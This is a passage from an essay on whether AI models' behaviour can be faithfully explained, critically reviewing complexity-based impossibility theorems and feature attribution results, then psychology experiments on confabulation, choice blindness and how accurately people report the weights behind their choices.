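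Rao's central result, the *complexity gap theorem*, is that an explanation simpler than the model by more than a small constant gives a different output from the model on at least one input. If their outputs matched on every input, they would be the same function, and the explanation's shorter program would also be a program for the model. That is impossible, because the model's complexity is defined as the length of its shortest program.

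The theorem follows almost directly from the definition. It guarantees only that there is at least one disagreement, which may be on an input that never comes up.

Rao takes the result to mean that no representation simpler than the model itself can explain it perfectly. That is true if "model" means the function being computed, but a file of trained weights can be vastly longer than the shortest program for the same function. An engineer could train a network with a million weights on the loan rule, and if the network learned it exactly, one sentence would explain its behaviour perfectly. For a large network, nobody knows how long the shortest program is. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general, and Rao substitutes practical measures such as the number of nodes in a decision tree.

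A stronger result, on average error, concerns functions of n yes-or-no inputs in which a coin toss decides the output for each of the 2ⁿ possible files. Rao's proof shows that, for nearly every such function, any explanation up to about 18 per cent of the length of the full table of outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the files. Rao claims the same for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but this is false for the longest ones. An explanation that copied nine tenths of the table and gave "refuse" for the rest would be wrong on about half of the last tenth, or 5 per cent of all files. With 20 inputs the table has 1,048,576 entries, so for nearly every function an explanation would need at least about 189,000 bits to be right on more than three quarters of them.

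Behaviour without any pattern has no short explanation, even an approximate one. This is an extreme case, and useful models must be some way from it. A bank, for example, can train a model on past borrowers only because their records contain patterns.

### Explaining one region at a time

If short explanations of the whole behaviour are inaccurate, we can try to explain only part of it. Rao defines a local explanation as one that only has to match the model in a neighbourhood of one input. The best local explanation of a given complexity can't have a larger worst-case error than the best global one, because the global one can also be used locally, where there are fewer inputs it could get wrong. The rule "high income is approved" is wrong for at least one of the eight files, but it is right for all four in which the applicant has no past default.

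A global explanation of a smooth function can be far larger than a local one. Suppose a model has d numerical inputs, each scaled between 0 and 1, and its output changes by at most L per unit of distance the input moves. One way to explain it globally is to divide the input space into small cubes and give one output for each. With L = 1 and a permitted error of 0.1, this takes 64 cubes for two inputs and about 1.1 trillion for ten. But within a distance of 0.1 from a particular applicant, a single number is enough, because the output can't change by more than 0.1.

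The trillion is only an upper limit, because the grid is an inefficient way to describe most functions. Rao also states a matching lower limit for every smooth function, but it can't hold for all of them, because a model that gives every applicant the same score is smooth and can be explained in one line. Real data may also leave most of the cubes empty. Rao shows that if inputs with 1,000 dimensions lie on a surface with 10, the size of an explanation grows with an exponent of 10 rather than 1,000.

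The result for local explanations also needs a limit. Rao claims that their complexity grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the neighbourhood and δ is the permitted error. For small neighbourhoods, the argument is the one just given. For larger ones, the proof describes a program that finds which small region an input falls into and returns the right number for that region, but the proof omits the bits needed to store those numbers. If the neighbourhood covered every possible input, the local explanation would be a global one and would need to be just as long.

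Local explanations are simple as long as they stay local, but a customer may apply hers to cases it doesn't cover. A high earner with no past default may be told, correctly for files like hers, that her income got her the loan. If she later defaults and applies again without a guarantor, the same explanation will wrongly lead her to expect approval.

### An impossibility theorem for regulators

Rao concludes from this mathematics that no set of rules can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. Rao calls this the *regulatory impossibility theorem*. People can understand explanations only up to some complexity k_human, and if nothing restricts what developers build, some models will exceed it. By the complexity gap theorem, any explanation that people can understand will then differ from such a model somewhere.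 Rao adds that the error becomes non-negligible as the model's complexity rises further above k_human. A regulator would have to limit the models, tolerate errors or give up on human understanding, and Rao thinks that several existing regulations ignore this choice.

The last step of the argument, from some error to a serious one, doesn't follow. It rests on a lower bound that Rao proves only for worst-case error. That bound is the smallest possible difference between the model's output and any other output, and it doesn't grow with complexity. It is always 1 for a yes-or-no verdict, and zero for a score that can take any value between 0 and 1, because another score can be arbitrarily close.

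The three aims can coexist if error is measured as an average. Suppose that a trillion files are possible, and the bank's model applies the loan rule to all of them except an arbitrary list of one million, for which it reverses the verdict. Describing a typical list of this length takes about 21 million bits, so the model is far too complex for a person to take in. Yet if all files are equally likely, the one-sentence rule matches the model's verdict 99.9999 per cent of the time, and most regulators would call the remaining error negligible.

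The theorem still applies if a regulator allows no mistake on any possible input. It may also apply on average to particular models whose behaviour is intricate over a large part of its range, but someone would have to show this for each model.

### What complete faithfulness costs

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, May 2026) takes into account how well the system does its job, which Rao's theorems leave out. It also covers systems that sample their outputs at random, as language models do. Such a system assigns a probability Q(y|x) to each output y, given an input x. The paper measures performance by the *log perplexity*, −log₂ Q(y|x), where y is an output that the environment calls for. Lower values are better. A system that gives the right answer a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits, and one that gives it a probability of 1 scores 0.

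A *completely faithful* explanation, by their definition, is a text from which a fixed program can calculate the system's output probabilities as precisely as anyone wants. Write ℓ for its length in bits, and C(y|x) for the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Then

−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the input or the output. The same holds for averages over all the inputs and outputs that the environment supplies.

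The proof uses the explanation as part of a compressed file. Anyone who has the explanation can work out the probabilities, and anyone who knows the probabilities can give each possible output a code, with shorter codes for likelier outputs. The code for y then takes roughly −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. Put together, the explanation, the code and a fixed decoding program are enough to produce y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that does so. (The term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) pays for marking where the explanation ends and the code begins.)

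Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions can't all hold:

- The environment is complex, so that C(y|x) is large on average.
- The system performs well, so that its log perplexity is small.
- The explanation is interpretable, and therefore short.
- The explanation is completely faithful for every input.

If the first two hold, the inequality can be satisfied only by making the explanation longer. This problem disappears in a simple environment. For example, if the right output is always a copy of the input, a perfect system and a perfect explanation of it can each be written in one line. Since people want language models to work well in a complex world and want explanations they can read, Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness.

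The length of an explanation matters because people can read and remember only so much. Someone who read non-stop at the average speed of 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A small language model with 7 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contains 56 billion bits, which would take 14 years to read. The record for memorising digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits. The weights of an open model are therefore useless to a reader, even though they are a completely faithful explanation.

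But the inequality allows an explanation to be far shorter than the weights. A program can always contain the output and print it, so C(y|x) is at most the length of y plus a constant, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than that. For an answer of 500 words, at 4.6 letters and a space per word and 7 bits per character, the limit is 19,600 bits. That is the length of another 500 words, which take about two minutes to read, and under a tenth of what the pi champion memorised. The limit is lower still if the answer compresses well, as English does, or if the system had several good answers to choose from, since the log perplexity then accounts for some of the bits. For a loan decision, the output is a single bit and the inequality requires practically nothing.

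An explanation can meet the definition without explaining anything. If a system always gives the same output for a given input, quoting that output is a completely faithful explanation of what the system does with that input. If the applicant asked why the bank refused her, a letter saying only that she was refused would meet the definition.

Suzuki and Wang add that an explanation of the whole system must be at least as long, up to a constant, as the explanation for any one input. This bound is weak, because the explanation for one input can be as short as the output. Applying the inequality to many questions at once gives a stronger bound. For example, a system might have memorised the ten-digit telephone numbers of a million people. One number takes about 33 bits, so for a single question the inequality requires no more than 33 bits of explanation. If someone submits all million names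 as one input, the output is the entire directory. An explanation of the whole system must then contain about 33 million bits, or three days of non-stop reading. A language model contains much more information than a telephone directory, so the same reasoning suggests that a complete explanation of its behaviour would be very long. Its length depends on how far the world's questions and answers can be compressed, and Suzuki and Wang accept that there is little hope of computing their measure of this.

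Suzuki and Wang prove that their conclusion doesn't follow if an environment's complexity is measured in the natural way, by the length of the shortest program that gives the correct probability of every output. They start with a simple set of probabilities and shift a tiny amount from one output to another whose shortest description is very long. The correct probabilities can be made as complex as one likes this way, yet a system that ignores the shift performs almost perfectly and has a short, completely faithful explanation. As with the bank's list of a million exceptions, nearly all of the complexity is in details that hardly affect the result.

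### Scores for individual inputs

Another impossibility result doesn't depend on the explanation's length. It applies to *feature attribution*, a popular kind of explanation that gives each input a score for its contribution to an output. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, averages the effect of learning an input's value over every order in which the inputs' values could be learned. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim consider methods that, like SHAP, have two attractive properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and when two models are added together, each input's score is the sum of its scores in the two models. They prove that, for rich enough classes of models, using such scores to predict how the output would respond to a change in an input can be no better than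 guessing.

The loan rule illustrates the problem. Suppose the model approves an applicant with a high income, no past default and a guarantor. If all eight files are equally likely, SHAP gives her income a score of 11/24, and gives her lack of a past default and her guarantor 2/24 each. The scores correctly add up to 15/24, the difference between her approval, counted as 1, and the average approval rate of 3/8. But the guarantor's positive score would mislead her if she took it as advice, because the model would approve her without a guarantor.

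Suzuki and Wang point out that this theorem covers only attribution methods and ignores the system's performance. The theorem has the advantage of being about a question people ask. Someone who wants to know what would happen without the guarantor can remove the guarantor from the file and run the model again.

### Length is not difficulty, and few people want everything

Rao uses program length as a stand-in for what a person can understand, which has no agreed definition, and so do Suzuki and Wang. But a short program can be hard to understand. For example, a program of a few dozen lines could scramble the digits of an applicant's file with a hash function (a recipe designed to make its results look random) and approve the loan if the first bit of the result is 1. A person could read the program but couldn't predict a verdict without working through the entire calculation. Rao's scheme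 counts this model as highly interpretable, because it treats a function as simple enough for humans exactly when it has a short program. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge a related limitation in their own work. They count the length of a program but not the number of steps it takes to run, and large neural networks use the same parameters many times over.

For their impossibility proof, Suzuki and Wang need to assume only that every interpretable explanation is short. Short programs that nobody understands don't undermine the proof, since they only make explaining harder, but long explanations that people do understand could. Suzuki and Wang consider the string "01" repeated a million times, and reply that anything so regular has a short equivalent.

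That reply doesn't cover the telephone directory, which has no short equivalent. People understand a directory because it is in alphabetical order and they can look up one entry without reading the others. Statute books and repair manuals work the same way. A long account of an AI system might too, if it came in parts that a reader could check separately, with a reliable way of finding the part that applies. Whether real systems divide up this neatly is an empirical question that the theorems don't bear on. Some readers also need to hold the whole account in mind, such as an auditor who must certify that a model never does a certain thing.

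The other difficulty is that the theorems mostly rule out explanations of a system's whole behaviour, which few people want. Everyday explanations deliberately leave out nearly all the causes. An applicant refused by a bank, for example, doesn't expect its letter to let her work out the bank's decision on everyone else. Suzuki and Wang agree that explanations should cover the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, but their inequality doesn't apply to such partial explanations, and they leave the limits on those to future work. They cite a study by Marco Bressan and colleagues of a narrower question with a more practical answer, which is how closely a decision tree of a given height can approximate a model.

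Rao's average-error version of ε_f(k) suits the practical question because it gives the lowest average error that an explanation of each size could achieve. Nobody can compute it over all programs, so researchers have to choose a class of explanations and measure how well those explanations do on real networks. Rao also proposes that an explanation requirement should specify a purpose, the inputs relevant to it, the form of explanation allowed, the largest tolerable error and the greatest complexity the reader can manage. This fits the definitions of explainability that specify an audience and a context, and it gives numbers for most of what they leave open.

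The choice of relevant inputs can determine how much of a model's behaviour a rule explains. The rule "High income is approved" is right about seven files out of eight, which might be good enough for a bank's brochure. But it is wrong about every high earner whose application is refused, and these applicants have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

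## Experiments in which people misstate the causes of their choices

Psychologists can't rerun a loan officer's decision with one fact in the file changed, as a bank can with its model, so they test many people instead. They give two groups slightly different versions of a situation, and if the groups choose differently, the difference between the versions had an effect. Then they ask everyone for their reasons. Other experimenters hide the cause from the person who has to explain it, or hand people an option they rejected and ask why they chose it. In all these experiments, the experimenters can check people's answers against something they know about the choice. Researchers have since tested language models in much the same way.

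### Identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson found the most famous result of this kind by accident. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Nisbett and Wilson had been trying, without success, to influence people through the smell of the garments. The order on the table influenced them instead, and they chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. A survey of 378 people with four different nightgowns also found a preference for the right.

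Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for reasons. The interviewer then asked directly whether position could have had an effect, and nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or were "dealing with a madman".

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who are asked for a reason judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than remembering how they decided. They base this judgment on theories that they mostly share with the people around them. Sheerness, unlike position on the table, is a plausible reason for preferring a pair of stockings. In another example, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and has checked only that his worst enemies weren't there.

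If this is right, someone who wasn't at the party should be able to explain his enjoyment about as well as he can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the idea with a job application. Participants read a long file on a woman who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether participants expected to meet her. Participants rated the woman on four qualities and then rated how much each factor had influenced each judgement. Observers, who never saw the file, guessed each factor's influence from a one-line description. The experimenters measured a factor's real influence as the difference between the average ratings with and without it.

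| Judgement | Correlation of participants' reports with the real influences | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Participants were right about what had influenced their view of her intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The observer's guess plays the same role as the baseline in a completeness ratio. By this standard, a loan officer who blames irregular income gets credit only for what his answer adds to any other banker's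 guess.

The test is a good idea, but its results are weaker evidence than they appear. Each correlation rests on only five averages, one for each factor, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.11 would run from about −0.86 to 0.90. Averaging also removes the differences between one person's judgement and other people's, which are what that person is best placed to know about. Testing whether she knows about them would require comparing her stated reasons with a pattern in her own choices.

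It is also hard to tell which participants in these studies were wrong about their reasons. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The experimenters expected that pair to bring "Tide" to mind. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never gave the pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. But going by these figures, about half the students who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, and for them a reason such as "My mother uses Tide" may have been correct.

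When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. These answers don't show much insight either, because for some words nobody reported an influence, and for one word 2.44 times as many students reported an influence as had probably been influenced.

People also report influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Some of them must have been wrong, unless the effect was too small to measure. Nisbett and Wilson admit that some students may have given the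 answer they thought the experimenter wanted.

### Did the interviewer ask about the right cause?

Ben Newell and David Shanks, in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences, argued that many experiments of this kind had not tested awareness adequately. A fair test should come soon after the decision, be sensitive enough to detect whatever the person knows, and ask about the information she used. The stocking interviews fail the last condition. A shopper who examines the pairs from left to right may compare each one with the best so far. If she tends to favour the latest, she will often choose the rightmost pair without considering position. (Nisbett and Wilson similarly suggested that shoppers habitually look around before committing themselves.) When she denies that position influenced her, she may be describing her own thinking correctly.

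*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics about introspection have confused a decision process with its causes. Introspection could at best reveal the process, so a person's failure to name something that triggered it is not evidence against introspection.

The objection is correct that the study can't show the shoppers didn't know how they had compared the stockings, since nobody asked them. But their answers still fail as explanations. A woman who says she chose a pair because it was sheerer implies that she would have chosen it from anywhere on the table, and the preference for the right shows that many of the shoppers would not have. A sincere report of this kind gives the wrong answer to someone who, like the refused loan applicant, wants to know what would have happened if the circumstances had been different.

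### The chicken and the shovel

The shoppers could see the order of the stockings, but in experiments on split-brain patients, the part of the brain that produced the explanation had apparently never received the information that caused the choice.

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. According to *A little history goes a long way*, the patients seemed so normal afterwards that the researcher Roger Sperry began experiments on cats and monkeys to find out what the fibres did. Experimenters later learned to present information to each half of a patient's brain separately. Visual information from the left of where the patient is looking goes to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand. Visual information from the right goes to the left hemisphere, which controls the right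 hand and, in most people, speech.

In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at the same time, a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right. He then had to pick related pictures from another set. His right hand pointed to a chicken, to go with the claw, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, to go with the snow. When the experimenters asked him why, only his left hemisphere could answer, and it had no information about the snow.

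He explained both choices with apparently equal ease, though one would expect the shovel to puzzle him. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* quotes him as saying, "Oh, that's simple. The chicken claw goes with the chicken". He added that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop. Only the first explanation was true. *Creative brains* describes the theory that Gazzaniga built on this and similar findings, that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" which can't tolerate uncertainty and connects whatever information it has into a story.

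The experimenters knew why the patient's left hand had pointed to the shovel, he gave a different reason, and nothing suggests that he was lying. This very clear case of confabulation proves that it can happen. But a few cases can't show how often it happens, and writers tend to retell the striking ones. *Split-Brain* describes another patient, Joe, whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after his right hemisphere had seen the word "Texas". His comments showed that he didn't know why he had drawn it, which is different from inventing a reason. A count of how often patients invented a reason and how often they said they didn't know would be more useful than either story.

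These patients also had a long history of severe epilepsy before their operations, and their hemispheres may be less completely separated than the textbook account suggests. *Visual integration across fixation* reports that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in view and report them in speech or with either hand. In its own tests on a patient known as DDC, comparisons between shapes on opposite sides seemed to be split when he responded automatically but unified when he responded deliberately. The shovel result still stands, because whatever reached the patient's speaking hemisphere was not enough to give him the right reason. But these findings make it harder to treat the experiment as a clean demonstration of one half of the brain explaining what the other did. Experiments on people with intact brains are needed to find out whether they have an "interpreter" that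 works the same way.

### Swapped photographs

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes such an experiment. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and said which woman in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. On three of the trials, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

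Participants reported only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. In most of the other cases they explained why they had chosen a woman they had in fact turned down. Johansson and colleagues called this "choice blindness". In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented the effect as a way to revive Nisbett and Wilson's research, which was widely cited but which no experimental programme had continued.

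Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, describe the reasons participants in the 2005 experiment gave. Some mentioned features that only the woman in the swapped-in photograph had, which can't have been why they chose the other woman. Others mentioned features missing from the photograph they were holding. This second group may have been giving their real reasons without noticing that the photograph no longer matched.

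People gave similar reasons for swapped photographs and for photographs they had really chosen. According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson and colleagues found no differences in emotional engagement, detail or confidence. They have since suggested that people may confabulate their explanations of real choices too. The similarity doesn't establish this, because the reasons for real choices could still be true even if improvised ones sound the same. But it does mean that nobody can tell whether a person's explanation is faithful from how confident or specific she is.

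Later experiments varied the design. In Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), supermarket shoppers sampled two jams or two teas, and the experimenters secretly switched the contents of the jars before the second taste. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with faces on a computer in Singapore. Sauerland and colleagues had teenagers choose between classroom chairs and younger children choose between toys or erasers. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach asked people to rate how sympathetic faces looked on a ten-point scale, then showed them ratings that were three points off. The experiments in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* altered people's decisions about whom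 they recognised.

| Study | What the experimenters altered | Reported at once | Reported or identified by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Choice of face, by card trick | 13% | About 30% |
| *Choice Blindness* | Choice of jam or tea | Not separately stated | No more than a third |
| Taya and colleagues | Choice of face, on a screen | 17% | Not counted per swap |
| Sauerland and colleagues, ages 11–16 | Choice of classroom chair | 10–11% | 55–58% |
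| Sauerland and colleagues, ages 7–10 | Choice of toy or eraser | 31–65% | 53–73% (toys only) |
| Sagana and colleagues | Rating of a face | 41% | Not reported |
| *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness* | Identification of a person | 19% | 61% |

The effect appears repeatedly, but its size varies too much for a single figure to describe. The 13 per cent that most accounts quote is near the bottom of the range. In three of the four rows with figures in both of the last two columns, the later figure is much higher, which suggests that many people noticed more than they reported. The exception is the younger children, whose detection of swapped toys rose only from 51–63 per cent to 53–73 per cent. Some of the later answers may be guesses, however. Taya and colleagues found that 81 per cent of participants, when told that the computer had tricked one of two groups, placed themselves in the tricked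 group, but they caution that nobody knows how many were guessing or confabulating.

People can also notice that something is wrong without suspecting a trick. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, experimenters altered participants' marks on a questionnaire and then discussed the answers with them. Participants corrected 61 per cent of the 161 altered answers, but 46 of the 54 never suspected a trick. When they corrected an answer, they assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

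### Noticing a swap without reporting it

Several experimenters have tried to find out what people know when they don't object to a swap. Sagana and colleagues told participants that some of their ratings had been altered and asked them to recall the originals. Participants gave the exact original rating for 43 per cent of the alterations they had missed and 52 per cent of those they had caught, a difference that was not statistically significant. They gave the false rating for only about 3 per cent of all altered ratings. They may have rated the faces again rather than remembered their ratings, but either way, accepting a false rating had not replaced their opinion.

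In a 2013 experiment, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues tested whether people could do better with help. An interviewer guided some of the participants through a careful description of how they had made their choice, and those participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues agreed with Nisbett and Wilson that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but argued that they can become aware of it with the right guidance. The result shows that people can say more about a choice than they do when asked a quick "Why did you choose her?" It is weaker evidence that guided people know their reasons, because a long conversation about a choice also makes it easier to remember which photograph one picked, and remembering that is enough to catch a swap.

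Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for direct signs that people notice swaps and keep quiet. Their 64 participants each chose one picture from each of 30 pairs on a computer. After eight of the choices, the computer displayed the rejected picture for five seconds as if it were the chosen one, while an eye tracker measured the participant's pupil. The participant then explained the choice aloud. At the end, the experimenters revealed the swaps, and participants tried to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet of all 30.

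The first experiment used colour photographs. Its 41 participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps at once, and later identified 115 of the 138 they had not reported, or 83 per cent. The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as most earlier studies had. Its 23 participants reported 60 per cent of the swaps at once, but later identified only 20 of the 68 they had not reported, or 29 per cent. Across both experiments, participants later identified 135 of the 206 unreported swaps, so Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5 per cent of the swaps they didn't report.

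Memory probably explains much of the gap between the experiments. The colour photographs had varied subjects, while unfamiliar faces with neutral expressions are hard to tell apart and remember. In the second experiment people later identified only 53 per cent of the swaps they had already reported aloud, compared with 86.5 per cent in the first. A memory test that misses nearly half the swaps people certainly noticed will also miss many they noticed silently, so the 29 per cent is likely to be too low. For the same reason, the low rate of later detection in the 2005 experiment is weak evidence that its participants had noticed nothing.

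The 83 per cent could be too high. A participant who missed a swap might see both pictures on the sheet, remember preferring the lake but talking about the mountain, and work out that the pictures had been swapped. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The combined figure also depends on how many unreported swaps each experiment contributed. If the two experiments counted equally, it would be 56 per cent. Ten people in the first experiment never reported a swap, and they account for more than half of that experiment's unreported swaps.

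The pupil measurements don't depend on memory, but they can be interpreted in more than one way. Pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, whether or not the participant reported the swap. Pupils are known to widen with surprise, but they also widen with mental effort, and an earlier study of choice blindness attributed the same widening to effort without awareness. In the second experiment, pupils widened even for swaps that participants neither reported nor identified later. Those participants may have noticed the swaps and forgotten them, or their pupils may have reacted to swaps they were not aware of. So the paper's claim to "conclusive evidence" that people noticed swaps without reporting them seems too strong if it rests on the pupil measurements.

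The participants' remarks are more convincing. One told the experimenter partway through, "I'm pretty sure I selected the other image," and added that the same thing might have happened before. In the first experiment, ten people never reported a swap, and nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

Eight of those ten also said they had given reasons for choosing the swapped picture. If they knew it was the wrong one, they were knowingly giving good reasons for a choice they had not made, which is not confabulation, because confabulation has to be sincere. The task made this easy, because the question was which picture had won higher ratings in a photography competition, and one can usually think of something judges might have liked about either. Grassi and colleagues have therefore weakened the case that people don't know what they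 chose, but confirmed that people can supply reasons for a choice they never made.

Polite silence can't explain all of these results, though. In Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), *The right face at the wrong place*, people rejected with very high confidence the outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. This suggests that people partly work out what they chose from clues such as where they pointed, and that misleading clues can make them accept an outcome they didn't choose or reject one they did.

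Explaining a choice may also affect later ones. Taya and colleagues had participants rate all the faces after making their choices. When people had only chosen, they rated the chosen face above the rejected one by 0.68 of a standard deviation. The gap was 0.91 if they had also explained their choice, but 0.38 if the faces had been swapped and they had explained choosing the one they rejected. About two weeks later the three gaps were nearly equal, between 0.54 and 0.58. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* cites longer-lasting shifts after experimenters altered people's answers to a survey of moral opinions. Similarly, a loan officer who wrongly says he refused someone because of her irregular income might give irregular incomes more weight for a while. His explanation would then be a better guide to his next decision than to the one he was explaining.

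### How far the results reach

These experiments cannot show how often people misstate their reasons in ordinary life, because they did not sample ordinary decisions. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than their participants at predicting which influences would matter. An error rate from such situations is unrepresentative, like an explanation's score on files chosen because they were exceptions.

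In choice blindness experiments, the experimenter asks participants why they chose an option they didn't choose, so the only true answer is to reject the question. People may go along with a false premise from an experimenter they have no reason to distrust, and still answer truthfully when the premise is true.

The evidence is mixed on whether people notice more swaps when a decision matters to them. Sauerland and colleagues told some of the teenagers that their headmaster would act on their choices. Those teenagers reported 11 per cent of the swaps, and the others reported 10 per cent. The chance of a prize also made no clear difference in the first experiment by Grassi and colleagues. But Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85 per cent of the swaps. Familiarity may matter more than the stakes, and a loan officer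 knows his files much better than anyone in these experiments knew the faces.

The officer's explanation could therefore be faithful, but his sincerity and fluency are no evidence that it is. People in these experiments were often sincere and nearly always fluent when they gave reasons that had not caused their choices. To test the explanation, someone would have to collect many of his ordinary decisions, work out what caused them, and compare those causes with the reasons he gave.

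## Studies that compare people's stated reasons with a model of their choices

Psychologists have made comparisons like this since the 1970s, usually with invented options rather than ordinary decisions. The experimenter describes each option by a few attributes, such as the size of a home and the quality of its kitchen, and varies them from one choice to the next. After enough choices, she can estimate the person's *attribute weights*, or how much each attribute counted. She then asks the person to state the weights and compares the answers with her estimates.

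This design differs from Nisbett and Wilson's experiments because it compares each participant's stated reasons with his own pattern of choices instead of a group average, and because researchers ask him about attributes he was supposed to use.

### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used the design in five studies with 1,144 participants. In two of the studies, people imagined renting a home and made a hundred choices between two homes. Each time, they saw a table that described both homes on nine attributes, and they had to wait seven seconds before choosing. A third study used real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and participants then had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. Morris and colleagues told everyone at the start to pay attention to how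 they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report on it.

The standard model of such choices gives each home a value,

V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉,

where the a's are the home's scores on the nine attributes, scaled from 0 to 1, and the w's are the participant's weights, from −1 to 1. The probability that she picks home A over home B is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))),

where β measures how consistently her choices follow the values. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen 0.20 and everything else nothing. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Then A is worth 0.715 and B 0.555, and if β is 10 she picks A about 83 per cent of the time.

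Many people take shortcuts instead. The renter might go by size alone and pick A. She might count every attribute she cares about equally, which favours B by 1.4 to 1.1. Or she might notice which home is better on each attribute but not by how much, and pick A because size matters more to her. These three shortcuts, their combinations and the full weighted sum make six possible methods. Morris and colleagues fitted all six to each participant's choices and found that only 40 per cent had used the full weighted sum. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used it, so they may have marked people wrong for correctly describing a shortcut.

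After the last choice, participants read descriptions of the shortcuts and rated how well each matched what they had done. They also reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
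| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's top three attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Named the fully correct method (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Average correlation for observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

Each correlation compares the nine weights that a participant reported with the nine that best fitted her choices. Someone who reported half of every fitted weight would still get a perfect correlation, so Morris and colleagues also measured the average gap between the reported and fitted weights. It was 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films.

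About half the participants in the housing studies, and 15 per cent in the film study, had used a single attribute. Their task was easy, because naming that attribute and no other would give a correlation of 1. But excluding them lowers the average correlations only slightly. The correlations also stay fairly high for each person's top three attributes, so they don't come only from people knowing which attributes they had ignored.

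People were less accurate at naming their method. They scored well above chance, but more than half of them got at least one of the three shortcuts wrong. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured predicted it, including how introspective people considered themselves. Confidence was a similarly poor guide in the choice blindness experiments.

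The averages may overstate how accurately people in general report their weights. Morris and colleagues excluded about a fifth of their recruits, for reasons such as failing comprehension questions, paying little attention or giving incoherent answers about whether they preferred more or less of an attribute. Some of these people would probably have given inaccurate weights too.

### What an observer can work out

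A renter could report a high weight for size just because she knows most renters care about size. She could also look back over her choices and find the pattern, as a stranger could. To test these possibilities, Morris and colleagues recruited strangers as observers. Each observer saw all the choices of one earlier participant, clicked the same buttons, and then answered the same questions about that person. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants had not been offered.

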